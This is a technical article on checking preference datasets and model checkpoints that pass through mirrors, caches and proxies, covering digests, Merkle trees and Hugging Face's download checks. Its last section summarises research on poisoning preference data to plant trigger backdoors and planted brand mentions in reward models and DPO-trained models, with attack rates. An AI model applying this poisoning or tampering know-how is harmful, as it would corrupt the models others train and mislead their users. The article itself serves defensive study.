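# Integrity of preference datasets and model weights distributed through mirrors and caches

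## What an alignment pipeline downloads and who handles it on the way

In alignment training, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further to behave as people want, for example by answering questions or declining dangerous requests. Few teams build everything they need for this, so most download collections of human judgements, models that imitate those judgements, and trained models to start from. Most of these come from a hub, a public site that hosts models and datasets. An artifact is any file or set of files that a pipeline downloads or produces.

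The largest hub is Hugging Face, where Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, counted more than 2.1 million models. Dragonfly's *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) names Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, as the two largest sources of model files. An artifact can pass through half a dozen machines between its publisher and the team that trains on it, and some of those machines may belong to people neither side has dealt with. The team therefore needs a way to check that it received what the publisher released.

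### Preference pairs, reward models and checkpoints

A preference dataset is a long list of prompts, each with two responses, one of which somebody preferred. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's training library TRL, gives about the smallest possible example:

`{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}`

Real datasets have the same structure but contain thousands of rows and much longer texts. The training program identifies which response to favour only by the two field names.

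There are two common ways to use the pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a team first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. For a prompt *x* with chosen response *c* and rejected response *r*, training usually minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,c) - R(x,r)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores "blue" at 2 and "green" at 0, the loss is about 0.13, and training changes little. Swap the two labels and the same scores give a loss of about 2.13, so training pushes hard towards "green". Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well.

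Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a frozen reference copy of the model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability the reference copy gives it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

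Which download matters most depends on the training method. In TRL, the programs that train reward models and run DPO read preference pairs, while two of the reinforcement learning programs, GRPO and RLOO, read only prompts. A team that runs GRPO or RLOO with someone else's reward model never handles the preference pairs. The reward model weights it downloads carry the effects of those pairs and of any changes a third party made afterwards.

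That file is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Reward models, reference models and finished chat models are all distributed as checkpoints, and large ones are split into several files. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, total 131 gigabytes in 30 files (Hugging Face, 2024), so a check that skips one file leaves several gigabytes unchecked. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish formats that store only weights or settings from those that hold everything a program needs to rebuild the model, and some of the latter can run code as the model loads.

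People also reformat datasets between publication and use. UltraFeedback, for example, is a collection of answers from several models, rated on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Its structure and column names don't match the format used by the TRL training library, so Hugging Face supplies a script that converts the dataset and uploads the result to the hub under a new name. Anyone who downloads the converted version relies on both the original publisher and whoever ran the script.

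### From the publisher to the training cluster

Suppose a university group in Europe publishes a preference dataset and a reward model, and a company in Shanghai wants to download both. Each stop in this table is common, though few downloads make all of them.

| Stop | What happens there | Who could change the file |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The publisher sends the files from an account on the hub | The publisher; anyone who holds the account's password or access token |
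| Hub | The hub stores the files and lists their revisions | Anyone with write access to the repository; the hub's staff; an intruder in its storage |
| Content delivery network | Servers around the world keep copies close to users | The network's operator; anyone who controls the hub's account there |
| Regional mirror | A server, usually not the publisher's, offers copies of what the hub hosts | The mirror's operator or hosting company; whoever takes over its domain name |
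| Company proxy | One in-house server fetches each file once for all staff | The company's administrators; an intruder on the internal network |
| Local cache | A folder keeps earlier downloads for reuse | Any person or program that may write to the folder |
| Shared disk | Many training machines read one copy | Any job or person with write access to the disk |

Even the hub consists of several systems. Its repositories use Git, a version-control system for source code that is poorly suited to huge files. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, which describes the hub's storage system, the repository therefore holds short pointer files, while the data is kept in remote storage such as Amazon's. A link to a large file on huggingface.co redirects to a different host. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* adds that when older upload software sends a file, it first goes to the previous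 storage system, and a background process later moves it to the new one. The hub may therefore change how a file is stored after the publisher has uploaded it, though the downloaded bytes should be the same.

HTTPS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, protects each leg of a download separately. It verifies that the client has reached the server it requested by name, and it stops outsiders from altering the traffic on that leg. If the server is a mirror, HTTPS shows that the bytes came from the mirror, but not where the mirror got them.

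The company in Shanghai might well use the mirror hf-mirror.com, which HF-Mirror presents as a public-interest project to help developers in China download models and datasets quickly and reliably. Users switch to it with one line that sets `HF_ENDPOINT`, an environment variable (a named setting on the user's machine) that Hugging Face's download software reads. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables* defines `HF_ENDPOINT` as the base address of the hub, with huggingface.co as the default, and suggests setting it for organisations that run a private hub. HF-Mirror's instructions set it to the mirror's address and recommend adding the line to the shell's start-up file, so that it applies to every later session.

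After that, a training script that mentions only the dataset's name fetches it from the mirror. A colleague who reviews the script sees nothing unusual, because the redirection is in the machine's settings. The variable also redirects the client's requests for the latest revision and its list of files, so the mirror supplies that information as well as the files themselves.

HF-Mirror's process for gated models and its download program both widen the operator's reach. Users must apply on the hub for access to gated models. HF-Mirror does not support logins, to protect users' accounts, so users get an access token from Hugging Face and pass it to the download command, which then connects to the mirror. HF-Mirror also offers its own download program, hfd, which users get from the mirror. If hfd were the only program checking a download, users would be relying on the operator's own code to detect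 tampering by the operator.

These risks remain even if the operator is honest, because someone else could gain the same position through a stolen server password or a lapsed domain registration. Hugging Face also does not fully support the arrangement. In *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录* (notes on fixes for several bugs in the client), padeoe, who set up the mirror, reports that Hugging Face stopped promoting `HF_ENDPOINT` after it closed its private-hub experiment, though the company said the variable still worked. He feared that support would slowly decay. A later edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables* no longer lists the variable. One of his interim fixes was to install older versions of the client libraries, which is awkward for a team that relies on those libraries for its checks.

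Mirrors are not rare, either, and people do not always choose them. Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* is the home page of a second public mirror that works through the same variable. Uni-Mol's *Weights*, part of the manual for a set of chemistry models, describes a tool that tries the official hub first and automatically retries with hf-mirror.com if that fails and the user has set no address. Xinference's *Download Sources* documents a model-running program that switches to ModelScope when the system language is Simplified Chinese, so two colleagues can run the same command and download from different companies.

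Many firms would rather download a 131-gigabyte checkpoint once than once per employee. Pulp's *Using with Hugging Face CLI* explains how to point `HF_ENDPOINT` at an in-house cache, and *Olah*, a small self-hosted mirror, stores files block by block as users download them. Pulp's sample address uses unencrypted http, so anyone who controls a machine between the cache and the user could alter the traffic without being noticed.

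Checks are similarly loose in Dragonfly, a system that spreads large files from machine to machine within a cluster. A sample configuration that Dragonfly (2023) published for Hugging Face downloads sets the software to ignore HTTPS certificate errors, so HTTPS no longer confirms which server it is connected to. Until Dragonfly added direct support for the two hubs in 2026, users had to turn each hub address into a raw link, which lost revision pinning, the practice of naming an exact revision instead of "the latest version". People do copy sample configurations, although a sample is not evidence of how careful companies run their clusters.

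The last stop for a download is a folder in the user's home directory, where Hugging Face's client stores its files. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists eight libraries and applications that use the same layout, including the Python library on which many training and serving tools depend. To find a file, a program reads a small text file to turn a name such as "main" into a revision identifier, looks in the folder for that revision, and follows a link to the stored data. In the documented steps, the file counts as cached if it exists. The stored data's file name is its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, but the lookup does not recompute it. On Windows machines without symbolic links, the file name does not contain the digest.

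Old revisions accumulate in the local Hugging Face cache because, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the client never deletes cached files on its own. Users can also move the cache wherever they like. On a cluster, the natural place is a shared disk, where everyone uses the copy that one person downloaded. One way to move the cache is to relocate the whole Hugging Face folder, which by default also holds the user's access token.

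### Tampering, poisoning and theft

Poisoning means altering training data or weights so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards body, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but usage still varies. The backdoor counts in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cover hidden changes to a model's architecture that respond to triggers. Here the term also covers triggered behaviour that training has put into ordinary weights.

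Tampering on the way and poisoning can overlap, because the first term describes where a change happens and the second describes what it does. A mirror operator who swaps labels in a preference dataset does both. A failing disk also alters files, but this isn't deliberate poisoning. Joint government guidance from May 2025, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), likewise treats the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as separate risks.

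Comparing a received file with the published one can reveal tampering along the way, but not a backdoor that the publisher put there. If the university group plants a backdoor in its reward model, the company in Shanghai will receive it even if every server on the route delivers the file unchanged, and the two copies will match.

Theft of weights differs from alteration because a thief only needs to read a private file and can leave the original unchanged. Secrecy and access control defend against theft. An openly published reward model has nothing to steal, but it needs as much protection from alteration as a secret one. Access tokens that pass through a mirror create both risks, because they can let their holder read private models or, if they grant write access, replace public ones.

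### What "verified" can mean

A download page or a script may call an artifact "verified", and the word can answer any of five questions:

- Are these the same bytes? Comparing digests settles it, provided the digest to compare against did not come from the mirror that supplied the file.
- Did the right publisher release them? A signature, made with a private key that only the publisher should hold, can show who approved the file. A matching digest from an impostor's repository cannot.
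- Is this the right version? Last year's dataset, which the publisher withdrew after finding bad labels, still has a correct digest and a valid signature.
- Did the publisher make the artifact as claimed? A reward model's description may name a training set that the actual training run never touched.
- Is a converted copy faithful to the original? Rewriting a checkpoint in another format, or at lower numerical precision to save memory, changes the bytes deliberately, so the original's digest no longer applies.

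A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and many developers seem to ask none of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security database were used in at least one public code repository. They then looked for recurring patterns in the Python code around those models, starting from 1,156 files in 817 repositories. They found no verification of provenance (where an artifact came from and who made it) in any pattern. The sample leans towards careless developers, since all of them were using a flagged model, and a company may run its checks in a deployment system outside the source code. Even so, the default is clearly to load files without checking where they came from.

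None of the five questions covers whether the artifact is safe to train on. An honest publisher can release a preference dataset in which a few hired annotators deliberately marked the worse answers as better. The bytes match, the signature is valid, the version is current, the description is accurate as far as the publisher knows, and no one has converted anything. Hubs scan what they host, and Digregorio and colleagues describe Hugging Face's scans for malware, suspicious code inside model files and leaked passwords. A malware scanner looks for programs that would attack the computer, so it would not flag a row that marks "green" as better than "blue".

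## Unchanged bytes: checksums, content addresses and what download tools check

A team can check its copy of a 131-gigabyte checkpoint against the publisher's by comparing digests, without downloading the publisher's copy too. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the digest change.

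There are more possible files than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist. A digest is useful only if nobody can find them, and for a hash function *H* that involves two separate properties:

- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given a file *x*, nobody can feasibly find a different file *y* with *H(x) = H(y)*.
- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

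Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the attacker can compare every file tried with every other. For a digest of *n* bits, trial and error takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a second preimage and about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. For SHA-256, that is 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸ attempts. A cluster that tried 10¹⁸ inputs a second would need about ten trillion years to find a SHA-256 collision, unless its owners knew a faster method than trial and error.

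MD5, an older function with 128-bit digests, no longer resists collisions. Researchers published the first ones in 2004, and a laptop can now produce one in seconds. Finding a second preimage is still infeasible. A known shortcut speeds up the search for very long files, but for a 4.4-gigabyte shard it still takes around 2¹⁰³ attempts, or some 300,000 years on the same cluster.

MD5 is therefore good enough when an honest publisher has fixed the digest before the attacker gets involved. A mirror operator who wants to replace a reward model would then have to find a different file with the same digest (a second preimage). MD5 is inadequate when the attacker makes the original file. A dishonest publisher could prepare two checkpoints with the same MD5 digest, give the clean one to an auditor and send the backdoored one to selected users, whose checks would all pass. A contractor who supplies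 part of a dataset could deceive an honest publisher in the same way.

SHA-256 closes this gap with little extra computation, so there is no good reason to choose MD5 for a new release. The encyclopedia article *File verification* reports advice from 2012 to use SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or SHA-3 for new digests. It also warns against relying on CRC32, a 32-bit checksum that detects accidental damage, because an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its CRC32 value.

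### Manifests and Merkle trees

A checkpoint in several files needs several digests. A manifest lists them by file name, as in this example for a checkpoint in four shards (the digests are invented and shortened):

```
a91c…  model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
5e07…  model-00002-of-00004.safetensors
c3d8…  model-00003-of-00004.safetensors
08fb…  model-00004-of-00004.safetensors
```

The user hashes each shard and compares each hash with its line in the manifest. If only the third hash doesn't match, only the third shard needs to be downloaded again. Hashing the manifest gives one digest for the whole checkpoint, and the publisher can cover all four files by signing the manifest.

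A Merkle tree also reduces the four digests to one, but it does so in pairs. Write *h₁* to *h₄* for the digests of the shards and ‖ for joining two digests end to end:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

Someone who trusts the root and has only the third shard can check it with two more values, *h₄* and *h₁₂*. They hash the shard to get *h₃*, combine it with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*, combine *h₁₂* with that, and compare the result with the root. If *h₄* or *h₁₂* is wrong, the result won't match, so these values can come from an untrusted server.

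A binary tree of digests saves almost nothing with four shards, but it becomes useful when a system divides files into small chunks. At 64 kibibytes per chunk, a 131-gigabyte checkpoint has about two million chunks, and a flat list of their digests takes up 64 megabytes. With the tree, 21 digests (672 bytes) are enough to check any one chunk.

With a naive tree, someone could write *h₁₂* and *h₃₄* into a 64-byte file whose digest would equal the root of the four-shard checkpoint. Designers avoid this by hashing data and inner nodes differently. *XET* (F. Denis, 2026), a draft specification of the chunk-based protocol behind Hugging Face's storage, requires a hash function with at least 128 bits of collision resistance that accepts a key, so that each kind of object can have its own key. The protocol uses the hash function BLAKE3 and builds a file's hash from its chunks, so running SHA-256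 on the downloaded file gives a different value from the protocol's file hash.

Neither structure reveals a missing file by itself. If one of four shards is missing, the other three will still match their lines in the manifest, so the check has to go through the list of names and confirm that each file is present. It also has to look for files that aren't on the list, since programs often choose what to load by file name.

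### When a matching checksum rules out tampering

People often reason that the checksum matches, so nobody tampered with the file. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The program hashed the same bytes that training will load, and compared the full digest.
2. The hash function is strong enough that no other file the attacker could produce has this digest.
3. The expected digest came through a channel the attacker does not control.
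4. Nobody had altered the file before the publisher hashed it.

SHA-256 is a strong enough hash function, but a matching digest shows that a file is unchanged only if the digest came through a trusted channel. That condition is usually the weak point, because the digest tends to be on the same page as the file or come from the same server, so someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too.

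If the company in Shanghai gets both the reward model and its digest from the mirror, the mirror's operator can replace the model and publish the replacement's digest, and the check will still pass. The check would still detect corruption from a broken connection or a failing disk. A client redirected by `HF_ENDPOINT` gets both the file and its digest from the mirror by default.

The company is much better protected if it gets the file from the mirror and the digest from the hub. To swap the file undetected, the mirror's operator would then need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. Thirty SHA-256 digests come to fewer than 2,000 characters, so even a slow connection to the hub is enough. Anyone who controls the publisher's account on the hub can still replace both the file and the digest. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because the mirror may hold an older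 revision.

If the company records a model's digest itself, it can later detect changes even if the hub made them. Suppose it saved the digest in March and downloads the model again in June. A match means the bytes haven't changed, regardless of who served them or what has happened to the publisher's account since. If the March copy was already altered, a match only shows that the June copy has the same alterations. The digest also has to be stored where an attacker can't change it. If it is in a file next to the weights on a shared disk, someone who can edit both can alter the weights and update the digest to match.

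### What Hugging Face's client checks

Hugging Face's client organises its cache by digest. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a version before 1.0, gives this example of a small model with two cached revisions (names shortened here):

```
blobs/
  403450e2…   321 MB
  7cb18dc9…   398 bytes
  d7edf6bd…   1.4 KB
refs/
  main
snapshots/
  2439f60e…/README.md          -> blobs/d7edf6bd…
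  2439f60e…/pytorch_model.bin  -> blobs/403450e2…
  bbc77c81…/README.md          -> blobs/7cb18dc9…
  bbc77c81…/pytorch_model.bin  -> blobs/403450e2…
```

A lookup goes from `refs/main` through `snapshots` to the data in `blobs`. Both revisions use the same weights, so the disk holds them once. This is content addressing, in which a file's name is derived from its contents. The hub's storage and content delivery network also use it, and the client's documentation notes that a copy cached there can never be stale, because a new version gets a new name.

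Large files have 64-character SHA-256 hashes as names, while small files in Git have 40-character SHA-1 hashes. Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017. Git adds a short header to a file before hashing it, so running SHA-1 on the README alone gives a value that doesn't match its name.

The client names a blob after its ETag, a header that identifies a version of a file and that the server sends before the download. Because the client does not compute this name from the file it receives, the name does not prove what the file contains. During a regular HTTP download, the client checks the file's length against the length the server announced, but it does not hash the file. A size check can miss the kind of change that matters most in a preference dataset. For example, swapping " blue." and " green." in a row can make the wrong answer the chosen one without changing the file's length.

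Pinning a revision only determines which cache folder the client opens, and does not add a digest check to the lookup. If the user names a full revision identifier and the file is already in the cache, the client returns it without contacting a server.

Later versions changed how files are transferred more than how the client checks them. Version 1.0, announced in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *huggingface_hub v1.0*), moved file transfers to hf_xet, a separate program for the chunk-based storage. According to Hugging Face's *Download Protocol*, a client requests a file by its hash, receives a list of its pieces, downloads them and joins them in order. It must reject the result if any piece has the wrong decompressed length. None of the documented steps hashes the pieces or the finished file, so a client can follow them all without comparing a digest, although the protocol gives it the values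 to do so. For regular HTTP downloads, Hugging Face's September 2026 release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.31.0*, still describe a file-size check, which now uses the size given in the download response.

A bug reported in 2026 shows that a cached file can have the correct name but the wrong data even without an attacker. Several file systems common on clusters, including Lustre and GPFS, can let multiple programs lock the same file at once, even though each lock is supposed to be exclusive. According to Hugging Face's June 2026 release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.18.0*, parallel downloads could then append to the same unfinished file and silently corrupt the cache. Since the client names each blob after the server's ETag, the damaged file would still have had the intact file's digest as its name. Version 1.18.0 fixed the problem by giving each download a new temporary file.

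To compare digests, the user has to run a separate command, `hf cache verify`, which Hugging Face introduced in late 2025 in *github huggingface/huggingface_hub v1.1.0*. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the command checks the files of a cached revision or an ordinary folder against their checksums on the hub and returns an error if any differ. Missing and extra files only produce warnings unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`. Without these flags, a script that checks only the exit status could go on with a checkpoint that lacks a shard.

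The command is also only as reliable as its source of checksums. If `HF_ENDPOINT` still points to the mirror, the checksums presumably come from the mirror. Running `hf env` beforehand prints the address in use.

### Defaults in other tools

Many teams load preference data through `datasets`, Hugging Face's dataset library, which has three verification modes. According to Hugging Face's *Builder classes*, the strictest, `ALL_CHECKS`, includes checking the number and checksums of downloaded files. The default, `BASIC_CHECKS`, skips those file checks to make the first use of a dataset faster, but still checks the splits, such as the training and test portions, against the dataset's metadata. If the metadata gives the number of rows, the default mode detects missing rows but not swapped labels.

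After the download, the library converts the data to Arrow format and stores the result in a second cache, separate from the blobs and snapshots. By default, it reuses this prepared copy whenever one exists. The hub has no checksum for files created on the user's machine, so `hf cache verify` can succeed while training reads an older or damaged prepared copy. Setting the download mode to `REUSE_CACHE_IF_EXISTS` keeps the download but prepares the data again, which is sensible after verification.

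Users who turn on every check may still not trust the result. In *Checksums?*, andrewghazi turned on `ALL_CHECKS` for a dataset of pathology images, then asked its maintainers for a list of checksums to verify the download by hand. They suggested loading every sample instead, and said that if this ran smoothly, the download had succeeded. That is a reasonable test for missing or truncated files, but it would not detect that every label in a preference dataset had been reversed.

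Other tools differ in whether they verify files by default. HfHub, a client for the Elixir programming language, leaves its SHA-256 check off by default. Users can supply an expected digest from a trusted channel, and HfHub returns an error if the file doesn't match. Meta's download scripts for Llama 2 and Llama 3 check the weights by default against a list of MD5 digests downloaded with them. Because the list comes from the same server as the weights, the check can detect a broken download but doesn't protect against whoever controls that server.

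OpenFL is a library for training one model across several organisations. Its *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* describes a different design, in which the library stores a root hash for a dataset and checks items against it as they load. This catches changes made on disk after the download, which a single check on arrival would miss.

The common default checks are weak. Hugging Face's regular HTTP download checks only file size unless the user runs another command, the documented chunk protocol requires only length checks, and `datasets` does not check downloaded files at all. These defaults make sense for people who mainly worry about unreliable connections, but a team that downloads through a mirror has to compare digests itself.

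### Reordered rows, missing rows and reformatted tensors

A file digest can also be too strict, because it changes when the bytes change even if the content a team cares about is the same. For example, Hugging Face automatically converts eligible datasets to Parquet, a compact table format, so the publisher's JSON file and the converted Parquet file can hold the same rows but have unrelated digests.

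Hashing the content instead of the file avoids this problem. To compute a row digest, a program writes the row's fields in a fixed format and hashes the result. It can then sort all the row digests and hash the sorted list to get a dataset digest that doesn't depend on row order. A tensor digest is computed the same way from the name, shape, number type and values of a tensor, one of the named arrays of numbers that make up a checkpoint.

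| Change | File digest | Row digests | Tensor digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rows in another order | Different | Same after sorting | Not applicable |
| Some rows missing | Different | Each remaining row matches; the full list does not | Not applicable |
| Same tensors in another file format | Different | Not applicable | Same, if the converter kept names, shapes and number types |

The fixed form for rows affects which edits the check detects. If the program hashes the three texts in the "The sky is" row alphabetically and without their field names, swapping chosen and rejected leaves the digest unchanged, so the check misses an edit that reverses the recorded preference. If the program trims spaces, it treats " blue." and "blue." as equal, although a language model may process them differently. Combining the row digests with XOR, a bitwise operation, is easy and ignores row order, but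 two identical digests cancel out, so someone could add the same row twice without changing the combined result.

Whether two orderings count as the same dataset depends on how the team uses the data. Order may not matter to a team that shuffles the rows and trains on all of them. But a team that sets aside the first thousand rows for testing will get a different test set, and one that wants to reproduce an earlier run exactly needs the original order. Reordering the rows changes the file digest but not the sorted row digest, so it is worth recording both.

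Missing rows are harder to notice because every remaining row is genuine. Suppose a preference dataset has 60,000 rows, and a copy lacks the 600 that teach a model to decline dangerous requests. A program that only checks whether each row in the copy is on the publisher's list will accept the copy, and so will one that checks each row's path in a Merkle tree. The program must also check that every row on the list appears in the copy the right number of times. It can then identify the 600 missing rows, whereas a file digest shows only that something differs. If the publisher lost the rows before hashing, all the digests match, and only an independent row count, perhaps in the paper that introduced the dataset, would reveal the loss.

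Checkpoints are often distributed in several formats. Hugging Face's command-line guide lists 26 files for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of the weights files are 548.1 megabytes each, one in PyTorch's format and one in safetensors, a format that stores only tensors. The TensorFlow version is 497.9 megabytes and the Rust version is 702.5 megabytes. A manifest can confirm that each file is unchanged, but not that the files hold the same model. Comparing tensor digests can confirm that, provided the converter changed only the packaging.

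Many converters change more than that. The script that turns Meta's original Llama weights into Hugging Face's format renames the tensors and rearranges the rows of some matrices to suit a different implementation. The model computes the same function, up to rounding, but its tensor digests no longer match. Lower-precision copies also fail the comparison because their values differ.

Tensor digests also leave out everything in a checkpoint except the numbers, including the settings file, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), and the code that some formats can run on loading. PyTorch uses one Python format, pickle, that Digregorio and colleagues classify as code-based. Two pickle files could hold identical tensors while only one also carries malware. A program has to open the file to compute tensor digests, so a team should check the file digest before loading anything.

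## What altered preference data can do to a trained model

When a digest doesn't match, the team knows that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Researchers have measured the effect of changes to preference data by altering a known share of the rows in a public dataset, training a model on the result and testing how it behaves. Most of them assume that a dishonest annotator contributes to an otherwise honest dataset, and they look for the smallest share of bad rows that achieves the attacker's goal. That share ranges from half a percent to a quarter of the dataset, depending on the training method, the model and the goal.

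### Reward models and the models they train

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a chat model answer any harmful request. They took about 42,500 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, where people had picked the less harmful answer in each pair. In a random share of the rows, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, based on Meta's open LLaMA-2 models. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

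| Altered rows | Accuracy with the trigger | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 74.6% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 74.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 74.1% |

Across the two sizes, altering 212 rows (0.5%) cut average accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

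Putting the backdoor into a chat model took about ten times as many altered rows as putting it into the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 using the poisoned reward models and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat models stayed harmless until about 5% of the rows were altered. With a second round of PPO training, 3% was enough for a weaker backdoor. An attack on a single harmful topic also worked at 3% but had little effect on other topics.

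One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning, a language model learns only from answers it writes itself, so a poisoned reward model can't reward a harmful answer that the language model never produces. The experiment also reused the altered prompts in the PPO stage. The attack is probably harder against a company that downloads only the reward model and uses its own prompts. But if the company uses the reward model to rank or filter data directly, the lower threshold of 0.5% applies.

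More recent work also suggests that reward models are easier targets than language models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples changes a model's behaviour more broadly. It compares reward models with the language models they were built from, after training both on the same 1,000 synthetic pairs of advice about subjects such as medicine and money. None of the language models shifted nearly as far as the reward models.

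An attacker who wants to promote something to every user doesn't need a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 pairs drawn from Reddit (1%), and 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also added some of the planted answers to the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model 11 billion. For each prompt, the language model generated 32 answers, and they trained it on the one the reward model rated highest.

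Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mention showed a rising trend and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. In ten of the 12 attacks that sought favourable mentions, the mention appeared in at least 95% of answers. A careful attacker would have little use for such a model, because it brings up a soft drink or an oil company in almost every answer. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five of the attacks that sought them stayed at or below 3%.

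Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *RLHFPoison*. They flipped 5% of the labels in a 330,000-pair safety dataset to make LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, write longer answers, which cost more to generate. They searched the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip. Without a trigger, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). When they tied the effect to a trigger in a second test, the poisoned model wrote longer answers on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it, so the trigger made longer answers more likely but didn't fully control the behaviour.

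### Direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to weaken the attack. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, compared with at least 4% with PPO. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

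The comparison holds only for an attacker who chooses the rows carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean data and used it to find the most influential rows. When they picked rows at random, DPO needed 4–5%, much like PPO. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the ratings for LLaMA-2 7B after five passes over the data show the difference:

- 0.5% of rows, chosen at random: 2.26
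- 0.5% of rows, chosen with the clean model: 3.42
- 4% of rows, chosen at random: 3.43

Training time also mattered. After two passes, the carefully chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, barely above the random 0.5% at 1.99. The best rows also varied by model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top rows, but LLaMA-2's had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train may therefore gain less from choosing rows. Without a trigger, even careful selection required about 25% of the data.

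Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same DPO attacks on 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that the effect depended heavily on the model. In one attack, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the frequency of these mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The effect also depended heavily on the trigger, with increases ranging from 5 to 97 points for a single target in Llama 3 8B.

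In a second attack, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of UltraFeedback to make triggered answers worse in one respect. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by at most 12.

They also varied the altered share from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relation between the share *r* and the frequency *f* of the planted mention. For Llama 3 8B and a car company's name, the fitted line is

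$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

With no altered rows, this gives a frequency of 0.06%. Each additional percentage point of altered data multiplies the frequency by about four, so it reaches 0.25% when 1% of the data is altered, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Under this formula, altering 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which is less alarming than Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. The formula also can't hold everywhere, because for Qwen-1.5 14B and the same company it gives a frequency of 140% when 5% of the data is altered.

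Altering many rows of a preference dataset doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an October 2026 test that adapted the PoisonBench procedure to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt mentioned it, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. With 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts with a Pythia model and on 7% with a Qwen model.

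The models had learned the poisoned preference, but the answers they wrote only partly reflected it. DPO changes how probable one answer is relative to another, and both can remain very unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of a poisoned answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while the normal answer in that pair falls from one in a million to one in ten billion. The model now ranks the poisoned answer higher, but it will almost always write something else.

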